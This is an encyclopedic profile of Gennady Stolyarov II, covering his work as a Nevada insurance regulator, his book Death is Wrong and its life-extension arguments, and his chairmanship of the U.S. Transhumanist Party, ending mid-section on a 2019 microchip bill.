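# Gennady Stolyarov II: actuary, writer and chairman of the U.S. Transhumanist Party

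## Who is Gennady Stolyarov II, and what does he do as an actuary?

Gennady Stolyarov II (born 1987) is an American actuary, writer and political activist. He is a lead actuary at the Nevada Division of Insurance, the state agency that regulates insurers. He works there on property and casualty insurance, which covers cars, homes and liability. He also edits the online magazine *The Rational Argumentator*, wrote the children's book *Death is Wrong* (2013) and has chaired the U.S. Transhumanist Party since November 2016.

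An actuary calculates the cost of insured risks and the prices and reserves needed to cover them. Reserves are money that an insurer sets aside for claims it has yet to pay. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as disease, ageing and death. Stolyarov's main transhumanist cause is indefinite life extension, which means using medicine to prevent or reverse ageing so that people can live without a fixed upper limit of age, though accidents could still kill them. He is also a libertarian, which means he believes that individual liberty comes first and that the state should do little beyond protecting it. His politics are unusual for someone in his job, because his employer decides whether an insurer may charge a given price.

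Most of the public record of his early life comes from *Gennady Stolyarov II*, a profile on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. The profile is apparently his own account. According to it, he comes from Minsk, then the capital of Soviet Byelorussia, and graduated in 2009 from Hillsdale College in Michigan with a degree in economics, mathematics and German. It lists more than 16 years of actuarial work and insurance regulation as of early 2026, so his career began in about 2009.

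### Checking an insurer's prices

An insurer's own actuaries propose a price. For personal lines such as car and home insurance, Nevada's Division of Insurance must approve that price before the insurer can use it, and the Division's actuary examines the data and reasoning behind it. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 686B.050* (2019), the legal test is that rates must not be "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory".

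Suppose, for example, that 100 cars of one type produce 5 claims a year, averaging $8,000 each. Claims then total $40,000, or $400 a car. If 35% of each premium goes to expenses and profit, the remaining 65% has to cover claims, so the premium is $400 ÷ 0.65, or about $615. A $500 premium would be inadequate because it would leave only $325 a car for $400 of expected claims, and customers would bear the risk that the insurer runs out of money. A $900 premium would leave $585 for the same $400 and begin to look excessive. Checking for unfair discrimination means comparing customers. If two drivers both have expected claims of $400 but one pays $615 and the other $750, the insurer needs a reason related to risk or cost.

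In practice the disputes are about the inputs, such as which years and which state a figure of five claims per 100 cars comes from. Stolyarov's *Predictive Modeling* (2020), a set of slides for a Casualty Actuarial Society seminar, is his most detailed account of how Nevada handles these disputes. The Division refuses catastrophe figures from other states, because Nevada has no hurricanes and hardly any tornadoes. It distrusts data from before or during the 2007–2009 recession, which hit the state especially hard. During the pandemic, Stolyarov warned insurers that a worsening credit record most likely reflected the economic effects of lockdowns rather than a customer's carelessness, and the Division would not accept it as a reason for higher premiums.

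A captive is an insurer that a business or group of businesses sets up to cover its own risks. A new captive has no claims history to check, so it can give the regulator only projections, including one of what happens if things go badly. In *Actuarial Considerations in the Preparation and Review of Nevada Captive Insurance Applications* (2018), Stolyarov complained that these adverse scenarios were often too mild, such as a single extra loss of $100,000. He also warned about coverage for tax losses in which each increase in the premium could lead to another, so that in theory the premium could grow without end.

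### Publishing the policy forms

By the end of 2011 Stolyarov was answering questions from the national press on behalf of the Division. That December the Wall Street Journal's *A Home-Insurance Trap?* reported on a study by Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, who had found that home insurance policies varied far more than buyers thought. The industry's standard form covers "risk of direct physical loss", but some companies had changed this to "sudden and accidental" loss. Such wording can decide a claim, as it did in 2007, when a federal judge in Minneapolis ruled for a unit of the insurer Allstate against a couple who had found moisture behind their home's stucco, because they had no evidence that the loss was sudden. Alex Hageli, of an insurers' trade group, disputed Schwarcz's reading and said that companies were often only restating what they had always meant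 to cover.

Schwarcz wanted the states to put policies online so that consumer groups could compare them for buyers. Nevada had started doing this in October 2011 with the ten largest home and auto insurers, and Stolyarov wrote to the newspaper that officials "hope that this is just the beginning".

Few states followed. In *Helping Homeowners Buy Insurance*, a 2024 rating of the states, Rutgers researchers found that only six, including Nevada, posted home policy forms. Only California and Texas also gave summaries, so a Nevadan who wants to compare two policies must still read the contracts. The Division's web page, *Policy Forms Used by the 10 Largest Home Insurance Groups in Nevada*, is still online, with a list of companies based on 2018 market shares.

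### Allstate and the price of staying put

Insurers have long charged prices that differ from those their actuaries calculate. They used to make these adjustments by judgement, for a whole territory at a time. According to a paper from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC 2015), in the 2010s they began using large data sets and statistical models to make more detailed adjustments, which might eventually be set for each customer. The industry called this "price optimization". One of the factors it used was price elasticity of demand, a measure of how readily customers buy less, or leave, when the price goes up.

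The two drivers in the example above each have a risk-based premium of $615. A model predicts that one of them will shop around after an increase and that the other will simply pay. An insurer that prices by tolerance of increases instead of risk can charge the second driver $700, although that driver is no more likely to crash than the first.

The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, and Consumer Reports examined a rare case in which outsiders could see the figures. In 2013 Allstate told Maryland's regulators that a new risk analysis had shown nearly all of its 93,000 customers there to be paying outdated premiums. The company proposed using a "retention model" to set how far each customer would move towards the new price, rather than moving everyone there at once. By Allstate's reckoning, two 42-year-old women in Baltimore County each needed an increase of about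 $1,166 per six months. The one already paying $3,611 would have paid $706 more, and the one paying $1,885 would have paid $86 more. The reporters' statistical analysis showed that increases could reach 20% for customers already paying about $1,900 or more, but were capped at 5% for the rest. Reductions were capped at half a percent for everyone. A 36-year-old man paying more than $7,500, about twice what Allstate thought his risk justified, would have saved $26.

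Allstate argued that gradual changes spare customers a shock, and that a formula is less arbitrary than the judgement it replaced. This defence has some merit for increases, since both women would have paid less than their calculated risk price. But it does not justify basing the limit on how much a customer already spends, or withholding a reduction, since a lower price would not shock customers. Maryland's regulator rejected the plan in May 2014 because it did not treat customers of similar risk equally. Allstate maintained that it had withdrawn the filing, and called the reporting misleading because the plan never took effect.

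Allstate and Nevada officials disagree about whether anything similar was used in the state. In a 2016 letter to Ohio's regulators, Allstate listed Nevada among 23 states where it used a retention model. Nevada officials told The Markup that, to the best of their knowledge, the company had never used one there, but an Allstate spokesperson insisted that it had. In California, The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022) reported expert testimony that the company had overcharged its most loyal customers by about $1 billion over a decade.

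In the 2020 article, Stolyarov commented on secrecy and complexity in insurance pricing generally, not on Allstate's formula. He worried that drivers cannot keep their premiums down if they cannot tell what raises them, and that a choice in some unrelated part of life might set off "a cascade of financial consequences". In his July 2020 slides, he addressed pricing by tolerance explicitly. A model may determine how far a price moves towards its calculated level, but only on the basis of characteristics related to risk. It may not use price elasticity, a tendency to complain or a tendency to shop around. The Nevada Division of Insurance had already set out this rule in *Bulletin 17-001* (2017), which the commissioner signed.

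### Reading a predictive model

Price optimization is one of several uses of predictive models. Most of the models that reach the Division turn a customer's credit history into an insurance score, and its staff thoroughly reviewed more than 45 of these between June 2009 and July 2020. Many insurers build their models as generalized linear models, formulas that estimate the effects of many characteristics at once. The Division cannot rerun the models, and Stolyarov listed its tools for analysing one variable at a time as Excel, a TI-83 Plus pocket calculator and "Mind".

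It therefore requires the insurer to show the raw data, the model's mathematical structure and the results, and to explain any proposed price that differs from what the model indicates. An insurer may keep a model secret from the public but not from the regulator. Proof that the model predicts well overall is not enough, since a good model can still contain bad parts. Stolyarov wrote that the staff aspire to read a model as they would a book.

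Each variable also needs a "rational explanation". The phrase comes from a draft NAIC paper, though Stolyarov said regulators had asked for the same thing for decades. It means a plausible account, clear to an educated layperson, of how the variable is connected with the risk of loss, but it doesn't require proof of causation. For example, Nevada does not let insurers charge people more because they have paid off a loan or owe nothing on a credit card, or base car insurance prices on air pollution figures or the behaviour of a car's previous owner. Insurers may consider a driver's own age and charge an 18-year-old more than a 50-year-old, but they may not charge a 50-year-old more for living among 18-year-olds.

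Under this requirement, the regulator may reject a variable that reliably predicts claims because no one yet understands why it does. Low-risk customers then pay part of the cost of insuring high-risk ones. It is also easy to invent a plausible explanation after the fact. Stolyarov's answer rests partly on public accountability. The Division has to be able to defend its decision to an angry customer or a legislator, and "If we cannot justify approving it, then we cannot approve it."

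He has said less about machine learning. Stolyarov's *Developments in Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2018) names gradient boosting as an emerging issue in Nevada. This method adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, so there is no single formula to read. He raised the choice of how many trees to use and the difficulty of describing their combined effect. The Nevada Division of Insurance's *Bulletin 24-002* (2024), which replaced the 2017 bulletin and kept its ban on pricing by elasticity, requires insurers' AI systems to meet the ordinary filing rules as well as a separate bulletin on AI. Neither bulletin carries Stolyarov's name, and his part in drafting them is not on record.

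### His post and qualifications

Official and trade sources from 2015 and 2025 list Stolyarov as a lead actuary. The first is the 2015 state payroll, published by Transparent Nevada under *Gennady Stolyarov*. The second is Insurance Business' *Nevada Division of Insurance*, a profile of the agency from when Ned Gaines was acting commissioner. Gaines held that position from July to early October 2025, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Ned Gaines Named Nevada Insurance Commissioner* (2025). The NAIC's *Insurance Departments* directory has also listed a colleague with the same title.

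Stolyarov is a Fellow of the Society of Actuaries (FSA), the society's highest grade of membership, and an Associate of the Casualty Actuarial Society (ACAS), one grade below fellowship in the body that specialises in property and casualty insurance. He is also a Chartered Property Casualty Underwriter (CPCU), which is a broader insurance credential rather than an actuarial one. He earned his fellowship through the Society of Actuaries' newer track in general insurance, another name for property and casualty. The society's blog published a post about it, "In Pursuit of SOA General Insurance FSA", in September 2015. A year later he praised the track's online modules in a promotional article by the society, *Practical Real-World Skills Gained Through Actuarial Online Modules* (2016), because building a generalized linear model himself had shown him what insurers do before they send one to the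 regulator. He was still an associate then, but by March 2018 his slides for an earlier version of *Predictive Modeling* (2018) listed him as a fellow.

While working through the exams, he wrote study material for other candidates. Between February and April 2015 he put together *The Actuary's Free, Open-Source Study Guide for SOA Exam GIADV* (2015), which he gave away on *The Rational Argumentator*. GIADV is the society's code for the exam in Advanced Topics in General Insurance. In 2016 the actuarial publisher ACTEX Learning published his *Practice Problems in Advanced Topics in General Insurance*, which has 473 pages and 613 problems with full solutions, according to the Lifeboat Foundation profile. The exam became more important in 2019, when the NAIC accepted the general insurance fellowship as a qualification for actuaries who sign opinions on property and casualty insurers' reserves.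 *The SOA GI Track Updates* (2020), published in The Actuary, lists Advanced Topics among the exams that a fellow must have chosen to qualify.

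## What has he written, and what does Death is Wrong argue?

Since the age of 15, Stolyarov has published essays, a novel, a play, a treatise on physics, musical compositions and fractal art, most of it free on a website he runs. Insurance is a small part of what he writes about. His best-known work, *Death is Wrong*, is a picture book that urges children to fight death.

### The Rational Argumentator

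Stolyarov's online magazine began on 31 August 2002, and its motto is "Reason, Rights, and Progress". It publishes articles on philosophy, politics and technology, including his libertarian essays, as well as stories, poems, music and study guides. Other writers supplied much of the early material. Stolyarov (2007), in *The Rational Argumentator's Fifth Anniversary Manifesto*, counted 500 features in the previous year and noted that a regular contributor might have 40 to 70 works on the site. He accepted a wide range of views, provided that writers argued for them civilly. Some contributions have little to do with politics. Rawlings's *When Matter Touches Antimatter*, for example, is a song that compares a dangerous love affair to the meeting of matter and antimatter.

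The magazine's subtitle is "A Journal for Western Man". Stolyarov explained it in a 2016 essay because the alt-right had taken up similar language. By "Western Man" he meant anyone who values Western civilisation and wants to build on it, including women, people born anywhere, and any rational machines or aliens we might encounter. He rejected both the alt-right's bigotry and the campus activists who, in his view, would banish the idea of Western civilisation.

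His yearly reports are the only source for the magazine's reach. Stolyarov (2019), in *The Rational Argumentator's Seventeenth Anniversary Manifesto*, put the year's page views at about 1.45 million, slightly above the figure from five years earlier, although the number of new features had dropped from 314 to 37. He blamed the drop mainly on his work for the U.S. Transhumanist Party. Old articles evidently kept attracting visits, but one person can account for many page views.

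He keeps all his writing on his own site because other companies kept deleting it. The e-book seller Lulu took down his novel in 2011, and in 2014 Yahoo closed a site where he had published 1,321 pieces. He spent most of his spare time that July saving them. He links this habit to his larger cause, describing a quest for permanence "in knowledge, in achievement, in existence itself".

Stolyarov wrote his novel, *Eden against the Colossus*, in 2002 and 2003. It is set in a spacefaring society that has recovered from centuries of war and decline. Stolyarov (2013), in *Second Edition of "Eden against the Colossus" Now Available for Free PDF*, called it a refutation of Daniel Quinn's *Ishmael*, in which a gorilla teaches that civilisation is destroying the world. *Implied Consent*, subtitled "A Play on the Sanctity of Human Life", is a futuristic drama in four acts (Stolyarov, 2013).

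In *A Rational Cosmology*, Stolyarov tries to settle the basic concepts of physics by deduction from axioms. He devotes one essay to the claim that the universe has no age, whereas cosmologists put the time since the Big Bang at about 13.8 billion years. He also complains that modern science makes all knowledge depend on narrow and expensive experiments, but *Death is Wrong* relies on such experiments and is better for it.

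### A vow at the age of five

*Death is Wrong* (Stolyarov, 2013) begins with Stolyarov's childhood in Minsk. At four, he asked his mother what happens when people grow up. She said they go to school. He kept asking "And then?" through university, work, marriage, children and grandchildren, until she came to death. He asked whether people did anything bad to deserve it. When she said it happens to everyone, he exclaimed that it was wrong.

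The adults told him that people live to 100, so he concluded he had 96 years left, which did not seem enough. He drew heroes aged 104, 115 and even 140, with very long beards, flying among skyscrapers on magic carpets. In 1992, he learned from Soviet war films that children die too, and he saw no glory in it. The following spring, on a bench in the Minsk Botanical Garden, he promised himself that he would "wage war on death".

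Stolyarov uses the story to suggest that children are right to be horrified by death and that adults have talked themselves out of that horror. He made the claim openly in a January 2014 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism. But children are also horrified by injections, so their horror isn't enough to show that death is wrong, and his case has to rest on his answers to the adults.

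### Six defences of death

After he moved to the United States at nine, Stolyarov noticed that people defended death in several ways. Some of these defences are very old. The MIT Press Reader's *A Philosopher's Case Against Death* quotes lines by the Roman poet Lucretius that already mention boredom, yielding to the young and overpopulation.

Stolyarov's best answer is to the objection that many people would rather die than grow ever weaker and live in pain. He replies that the same decay causes both frailty and death in old age, so treating it would prevent both. He wants to extend youth rather than old age. This answers the objection if the medicine works, but he does not consider medicine that only partly works and keeps sick people alive for longer.

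Stolyarov responds to the claim that ageing is natural with a list of long-lived creatures. Some lobsters have lived past 100, a rougheye rockfish may live past 205, and a giant tortoise called Adwaita reached 255 before dying of a wound. Researchers have found a 507-year-old clam and a 5,062-year-old bristlecone pine. In some species the risk of death does not rise with age, which refutes the idea that every living thing must wear out but gives less reason for hope about humans. Stolyarov's favourite example is a jellyfish, *Turritopsis dohrnii*, which can turn from an adult back into its infant form. A person who did the same would presumably lose their memories, which Stolyarov vowed in the botanical garden to keep.

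The following year, he gave a shorter answer to the news site TheBlaze, whose *Parent Quiz* quoted him as saying that living indefinitely is no more "playing God" than fire, farming or modern medicine.

To the objection that a much longer life would be boring, he replies that publishers bring out about 2.2 million books a year, enough to last someone who reads one a day some 6,000 years. He also hopes to write more music than Georg Philipp Telemann, who left over 3,000 pieces. These examples show that there would always be something to do, but bored people usually lack the desire to do what is available. Wendy Stolyarov, who illustrated the book, gave a better reply when she told TheBlaze that she would like death to become "optional for everyone", which would let anyone who tired of life choose to die.

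Stolyarov responds to the idea that the old must make way for the new by saying that people "are not yesterday's trash". This is hard to dispute morally, since nobody proposes killing healthy pensioners to free up their houses. But people also worry that judges, landlords and dictators would keep their power indefinitely. One of his own examples strengthens that worry. He tells children that a dollar in the bank at 2% interest would make them billionaires in 1,047 years. The arithmetic is right, although 2% inflation would leave the billion dollars worth only one dollar in today's money. If the plan did work, the oldest people would end up owning nearly everything.

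In Death is Wrong, Stolyarov is optimistic about overpopulation because there are more people than ever, yet most live longer and more prosperous lives than their ancestors did, thanks to technology that has multiplied food and energy. He adds that more people means more inventors, and that humans could settle the oceans and space. History supports him on the past, but as an actuary he might also have estimated future population. The world has roughly 130 million births and 60 million deaths a year. If all deaths stopped and births held steady, a population of about 8 billion would reach about 21 billion in a century. That is an extreme case, since accidents would continue and birth rates are falling, but it shows how much his argument relies on technology.

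Stolyarov's weakest reply is the one about heaven. He sees no evidence of an afterlife, doubts that a mind can outlast its brain, and would not trade a certain life for an uncertain one. Believers will not accept his premise, but they can still favor life extension, because someone who expects heaven can still take medicine to delay death.

*Death is Wrong* leaves out another objection, that people who want to live longer are selfish, though The Rational Argumentator (2013) had published a talk about it two months before the book's release.

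### From mice to people

Stolyarov describes four sets of animal experiments to show that longer lives are possible. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon found that changing one gene could double the lifespan of the worm *C. elegans*. Michael Rose had been breeding fruit flies for long life since 1981 and had reached four times the normal lifespan. Andrzej Bartke's genetically engineered mice could live for nearly 5 years instead of about 3. Stephen Spindler put mice on a restricted diet when they were already 19 months old, and they lived for 3.7 years on average.

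Stolyarov converts both mouse results into human terms by simple proportion. Five years is 5/3 of a mouse's three years, and 5/3 of 80 is about 133, so Bartke's result would mean an average human lifespan of 133 years. Spindler's would mean 99. The diet started at 19 months, a little over half of a mouse's three years, so Stolyarov compares it to a human treatment that starts at age 42. He does not do the same calculation for worms and flies.

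| Animal | Method | Lifespan multiplied by | The same multiple of 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | One changed gene | 2 | 160 |
| Fruit fly | Selective breeding | 4 | 320 |
| Mouse | Genetic engineering | about 1.67 | 133 |
| Mouse | Restricted diet from middle age | about 1.23 | 99 |

Nobody expects humans to match the gains in Rose's flies, which would mean living to 320. Lifespan has increased by much smaller multiples in mice than in flies, and humans may gain even less, because we already live unusually long for animals of our size. Wild mice mostly die young, from cold or predators, so natural selection has done little to favor mouse bodies that last. A change that helps a mouse may therefore give it something humans already have.

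Like Bartke's longest-lived mice, people with Laron syndrome, a rare inherited condition, cannot respond to growth hormone. They seem to get less cancer and diabetes than their relatives, but they do not live to 133. The evidence on diet is mixed too. Of two long American studies of rhesus monkeys, one found that eating less lengthened life and the other did not.

The figure of 133 is also flawed because Stolyarov derives an average human lifespan from the age of one record-breaking mouse, "nearly 5 years". That age should be compared with the human record of 122, which Jeanne Calment of France set in 1997 and still holds. The result also depends on the normal mouse lifespan he starts from. Many laboratory mice live closer to two and a half years than three, and starting from two and a half, the same calculation gives 160.

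Only Spindler's diet began in adult animals, and it produced the smallest gain. The other methods changed the animals' genes through genetic engineering or many generations of breeding, so they would not help children who are already born.

### SENS and the race against damage

Stolyarov's hopes for people already alive rest on Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing whose work he discovered in 2004. De Grey's programme is called Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). Senescence is the body's decline with age, and de Grey proposes to repair the damage behind it without first understanding every process that causes that damage.

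The book's appendix sorts the damage into seven kinds:

- misshapen proteins that gather outside cells
- crosslinks, which bind proteins outside cells together and stop them working
- senescent cells, which no longer do their job and poison their neighbours
- waste that builds up inside cells
- mutations in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that turn food into energy
- mutations in the DNA of the cell's nucleus, which can cause cancer
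- the loss of cells that the body fails to replace

Stolyarov notes that scientists had known all seven categories since 1982 and had found no others in 31 years, which he takes as a strong sign that the list is complete. But they may have found no others partly because the categories are broad. "Cell loss" alone covers weak muscles, dying neurons and a failing immune system, so a new discovery can usually fit into an existing category.

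The treatments would not have to be perfect at first. Stolyarov imagines a 40-year-old patient whose body doctors restore to its condition at 25. The patient returns every ten years, and the methods improve in the meantime. Even if each visit removed only six of the past decade's ten years of damage, the patient would age four years per decade and take a century, instead of 40 years, to go from the condition of a 40-year-old to that of an 80-year-old. Scientists would have 60 extra years to find something better. De Grey calls the point at which treatments improve faster than patients decline "longevity escape velocity".

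The logic is sound, but it assumes that improvements will continue and that every kind of damage can be repaired. If only six of the seven kinds were curable, the seventh would still kill people.

Stolyarov writes that people who survived the first few decades of treatment for ageing would have an "excellent chance" of living for 1,000 years or more. A young American adult has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year. Someone who kept that risk from the age of 25 would have about a 38% chance of reaching 1,000. For the chance to be excellent, there would also have to be far fewer car crashes and murders, which a cure for ageing would not prevent.

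De Grey thought in 2013 that the first person to reach the age of 1,000 might already be 70. That person would now be 83, and SENS is still a research programme, not an available treatment. The book directs readers to the SENS Research Foundation, which merged with another longevity charity in 2024. De Grey started the Longevity Escape Velocity (LEV) Foundation in 2022, and Stolyarov has been its treasurer since September of that year.

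The foundation's main project tests whether several treatments work better together than alone. Its first study began in 2023 with about 1,000 middle-aged mice. It combined rapamycin, a drug that lengthens life in mice, with a drug against senescent cells, a gene therapy and transplants of blood-forming stem cells. The goal was to add at least 12 months to both the average and the maximum lifespan in mice first treated at 18 months or later. The study fell short of that goal, and the foundation turned to a second round with other treatments. The project is a stricter test than most of those in *Death is Wrong* because it starts with ageing adults, as any treatment for the parents of the book's readers would have to. A treatment that succeeded in mice would still have to be shown to work in people.

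### A thousand free copies

Stolyarov chose to write for children because he thinks people learn to accept death in childhood and that this acceptance is best countered at the same age. He told Zoltan Istvan, who founded the U.S. Transhumanist Party the next year, that the book suits most children aged eight and over, though he himself would have treasured it at four. In *A Children's Book Ponders Death*, Istvan (2013) wrote that the book was fun to read.

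The blunt title was deliberate. In his essay for the IEET, Stolyarov called death a worse wrong than slavery and took William Lloyd Garrison as his model. Garrison, an American abolitionist, demanded immediate abolition while expecting it to come gradually. This may be a shrewd campaigning tactic, but the comparison fails in one respect, because a slaveholder could free his slaves immediately, while nobody can yet end ageing.

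In early 2014 the Movement for Indefinite Life Extension, a loose network of activists, voted on which project to support and chose Stolyarov's plan to raise $5,000 and give away 1,000 copies of *Death is Wrong*. Schulke (2014) reported in *“Death is Wrong” Fundraiser* that the appeal ran from 23 February to 23 April and raised $5,141 in 92 contributions. The Life Extension Foundation gave almost a quarter of the total in a single gift of $1,255. Activists could ask for as many copies as they thought they could place with children, schools or libraries, if they described their plan and promised not to sell any.

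By Stolyarov's count, all 1,029 copies had gone out to 14 countries by 7 August 2014. He then made the electronic editions free, and by August 2015 people had downloaded 3,440 copies from his site. By then the book had also been translated into Russian, Spanish and French. The number of children who have read it is unknown.

The campaign also drew critics' attention to the book. Joelle Renstrom, in Slate's *The Most Terrifying Kids' Book* (2014), warned that children might grow up not only afraid of death but "also afraid of failing to fix it". Mark Shrayber wrote in Jezebel that death kept him awake at night too, but he doubted that anyone should sell this idea to children, especially without discussing how complicated the results could be. Meghan Neal wrote in Motherboard that the plan was "more than a little bit creepy", but that Stolyarov might have a point.

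Others liked the book, including Leanne Butkovic of Fast Company, who thought its language sugary enough to draw children in and its message positive. Franson (2015), in a piece also titled *Death is Wrong*, praised Stolyarov for not talking down to his readers. Some supporters of the cause had practical doubts. One reader commenting on *More Attention for "Death is Wrong"*, a post on Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for research on ageing, passed on a complaint from Amazon reviewers that the book dwells on excuses for death and says too little about how to reverse ageing. Another thought the people to persuade were adults with money.

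Stolyarov told TheBlaze that he knew some people found the book creepy. He answered that many children are outraged when they first hear of death and have nowhere to turn for confirmation that they are right, and that he hoped to inspire future researchers and activists. Neither point addresses Renstrom's objection, which is about the child who takes up the fight and loses. The book's last page partly supports her objection. Stolyarov asks the reader, "will you give in to the wrong", and suggests that the person who conquers death may be "you". He also warns that the future is never certain, but an eight-year-old may well remember the question better than the warning.

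His own childhood fits both views. The thought of death visibly upset him, and he grew more alarmed as he learned how many ways there are to die. The fear also kept him away from cigarettes and loose manhole covers, and gave him a purpose he still has. Nobody has studied how the book affected the children who received it. The youngest of its intended readers in 2014 were about eight, so they are only now reaching the age when they might start working in a laboratory.

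## What has he done in politics, in Nevada and as party chairman?

Stolyarov came to party politics from libertarian writing. As a student, he coordinated the Hillsdale Classical Liberal Organization. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he has written for *Le Québécois Libre*, a libertarian web magazine from Quebec, and for the Ludwig von Mises Institute, an Alabama think tank that argues for free markets with almost no state intervention.

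In *Politics Drops Its Pretenses* (2019), which *The Rational Argumentator* reprinted, Jeff Deist, then the institute's president, argued that mass democracy in a country as large as America breeds strife. He had little hope for elections and called for an "anti-politics movement". Stolyarov agrees about the strife but proposes to remedy it with more parties and better voting rules.

His documented part in Nevada's libertarian politics is small. In February 2019 he spoke to the Young Americans for Liberty chapter at the University of Nevada, Reno, about ranked voting, easier ballot access and shorter campaigns. He also ran in 2018 for the board of the Indian Hills General Improvement District, a local body just south of Carson City.

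### The Nevada Transhumanist Party

Stolyarov is a founder and the chief executive of the Nevada Transhumanist Party, which registered with the state on 31 August 2015, according to its *Constitution and Bylaws*. To register, a party's founders file a certificate of existence, which makes the party official but does not put its candidates on the ballot.

The Nevada Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 292* (2021) sets out three ways for a minor party to qualify for the ballot. One of its candidates can win votes equal to 1% of the total cast for the U.S. House of Representatives at the last general election, 1% of the state's registered voters can name the party on their registration forms, or the party can submit a petition with signatures equal to 1% of that House vote. Nevada does not allow write-in votes, so a new party needs registrations or signatures. The state had roughly 1.9 million registered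 voters in early 2021, so a party using the registration route would have needed about 19,000 people to register with it.

The party's platform combines libertarian demands with one that many libertarians reject. The party would abolish property taxes, replace income tax with a flat sales tax on purchases from large companies, end energy subsidies and the war on drugs, and recognise Liberland and two other micronations (tiny self-declared states). But it would also replace all welfare programmes with a universal basic income, which would pay every citizen enough to live on.

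That tax would have to be high. Paying $15,000 a year to each of about 315 million citizens would cost about $4.7 trillion, and American consumers spend about $20 trillion a year. A tax on every purchase would need a rate of about 24% to cover the basic income alone, and the rate would have to be higher because the party would exempt small businesses.

The chief executive can add to this platform simply by publishing a statement. One, dated 9 November 2016, the day after Donald Trump won the presidency with fewer popular votes than Hillary Clinton, called for abolishing the Electoral College, holding all primaries on one day and introducing ranked voting.

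### Taking over from Istvan

Eight days later Stolyarov became chairman of the U.S. Transhumanist Party (USTP), according to *Against Hypocrisy*, an essay about a section of the party's platform. Zoltan Istvan had founded the party in October 2014 and been its presidential candidate, touring the country in a coffin-shaped "Immortality Bus". He was not on the ballot in any state and received 95 write-in votes. He stepped down after the campaign.

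Stolyarov turned the U.S. Transhumanist Party from what had been largely one man's campaign into an organisation with rules. Its new constitution contains three core ideals that members cannot change. The first is support for "significant life extension achieved through the progress of science and technology". The other two are a politics guided by reason, science and secular values, and the reduction of existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Members decided the rest of the platform, adopting 82 planks in six electronic votes during 2017.

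They use ranked-preference voting, in which people rank the options, and the weakest drops out and passes its votes on until one option wins. The method can settle matters as small as the wording of a sentence. Suppose nine members are choosing between three versions of a plank:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

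If each of the nine members cast one vote, A would win with four, although the other five like it least. In a ranked vote, B drops out because it has the fewest first choices. Its two supporters put C second, so C wins by five votes to four.

Stolyarov (2024), in *U.S. Transhumanist Party and Nevada Transhumanist Party Positions on 2024 Nevada Ballot*, wrote that this method "eliminates the incentive to vote strategically". It reduces that incentive, but the same nine ballots show that some remains. The four supporters of A end up with C, their last choice. If two of them had put B first, A would have dropped out and B would have beaten C six to three. Stolyarov wants to free people from voting for the lesser evil, but these voters would have done better by doing so.

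### The politics of abundance

Stolyarov explained the party's thinking in *The United States Transhumanist Party and the Politics of Abundance*, a 60-page chapter in *The Transhumanism Handbook* (2019). He blames most of society's problems, including the state of its politics, on a scarcity of material resources and time. Since new technologies could greatly reduce that scarcity, he thinks a party that promotes them can be both more ambitious and more civil than its rivals. In *Progress in the Politics of Abundance*, a talk he gave in August 2019, he said that people evolved to believe one side can gain only if another loses, and that politics has to overcome this habit of mind.

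Scarcity cannot fully explain polarization, since Americans produce roughly four times as much per person as in 1950, yet their two main parties are further apart. In *Overcoming Polarization Through Transhumanism*, Stolyarov (2024) listed more causes, including demagogues, a power elite that sets people against one another, and winner-take-all elections, which tend to leave only two large parties.

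Some disputes are about rights rather than resources. The USTP is neutral on abortion, which it regards as a conflict of rights that today's technology cannot resolve. It hopes that artificial wombs will one day let a woman end a pregnancy without ending the life of the fetus. But people would still disagree about whether the law could require her to use one and who should raise the child.

### Three nominees and no place on the ballot

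In Future Grind's 2018 podcast *The State of Transhumanist Politics with Gennady Stolyarov II*, Stolyarov argued that transhumanism can transcend both libertarianism and socialism. Johannon Ben Zion became his party's next presidential nominee by winning a nine-candidate primary in 2019, and took part in a debate for lesser-known candidates in Chicago the following March. But in June 2020 he left to seek the Reform Party's nomination, saying that the USTP was incompatible with his techno-progressivism, which holds that democracy and social equality should accompany technological progress.

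His running mate, Charlie Kam, a film producer and longevity organiser, replaced him as the nominee. In August Kam chose Liz Parrish, the head of a gene therapy company, to run for vice president.

For 2024 the party endorsed Tom Ross, its former director of media production, who won 62.02% of the vote in a May 2023 primary. He chose Daniel Twedt as his running mate and appointed an AI as a campaign manager. In July 2024 the Libertarian, Green and Constitution candidates debated in Las Vegas. Two days later, Ross, Twedt and colleagues answered the same questions in a video, *U.S. Transhumanist Party Candidates Tom Ross and Daniel Twedt Respond* (2024). Neither Kam nor Ross had ballot access in any state.

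### What the membership figures measure

The New York Times put the party's membership at close to 880 in May 2018. The party counted its thousandth member that July and had more than 1,600 by October 2019. Stolyarov put membership at over 3,500 in a letter to legislators, the U.S. Transhumanist Party's *Support for Innovation Zones* (2021). The Lifeboat Foundation profile gives a figure of over 4,800 in January 2026. By these figures, growth has slowed from about 65 new members a month between July 2018 and September 2021 to about 25 a month since then.

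These figures count sign-ups. Membership is free, and the party says the form takes less than a minute. People who cannot vote in the United States can join as allied members, a category open to "any being capable of logical reasoning and of the expression of political opinions". Of the first 1,000 members, 296 were allied. Allied members can vote in the party's internal elections, so people abroad can help choose its candidate for U.S. president.

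Some members may not know they belong. David Colborne, a Libertarian Party official, wrote in The Nevada Independent's *Microchipping weirds me out, too, but banning goes too far* that he had recently learned he had been a member since November 2016, though he did not remember joining.

In his 2024 slides, Stolyarov acknowledged that the movement was "organizationally spread thin". He wrote that it had plenty of thinkers but needed about 15 well-trained people to carry out projects.

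### Microchips and a company town

The party's clearest success came at the Nevada Legislature in 2019. Assembly Bill 226 began as a ban on forced microchip implants. Its sponsor, Skip Daly, then extended it to voluntary implants, and the Assembly passed it unanimously. People at a computer security convention in Las Vegas had been getting voluntary implants for years, and under the bill each implant could have led to felony charges.

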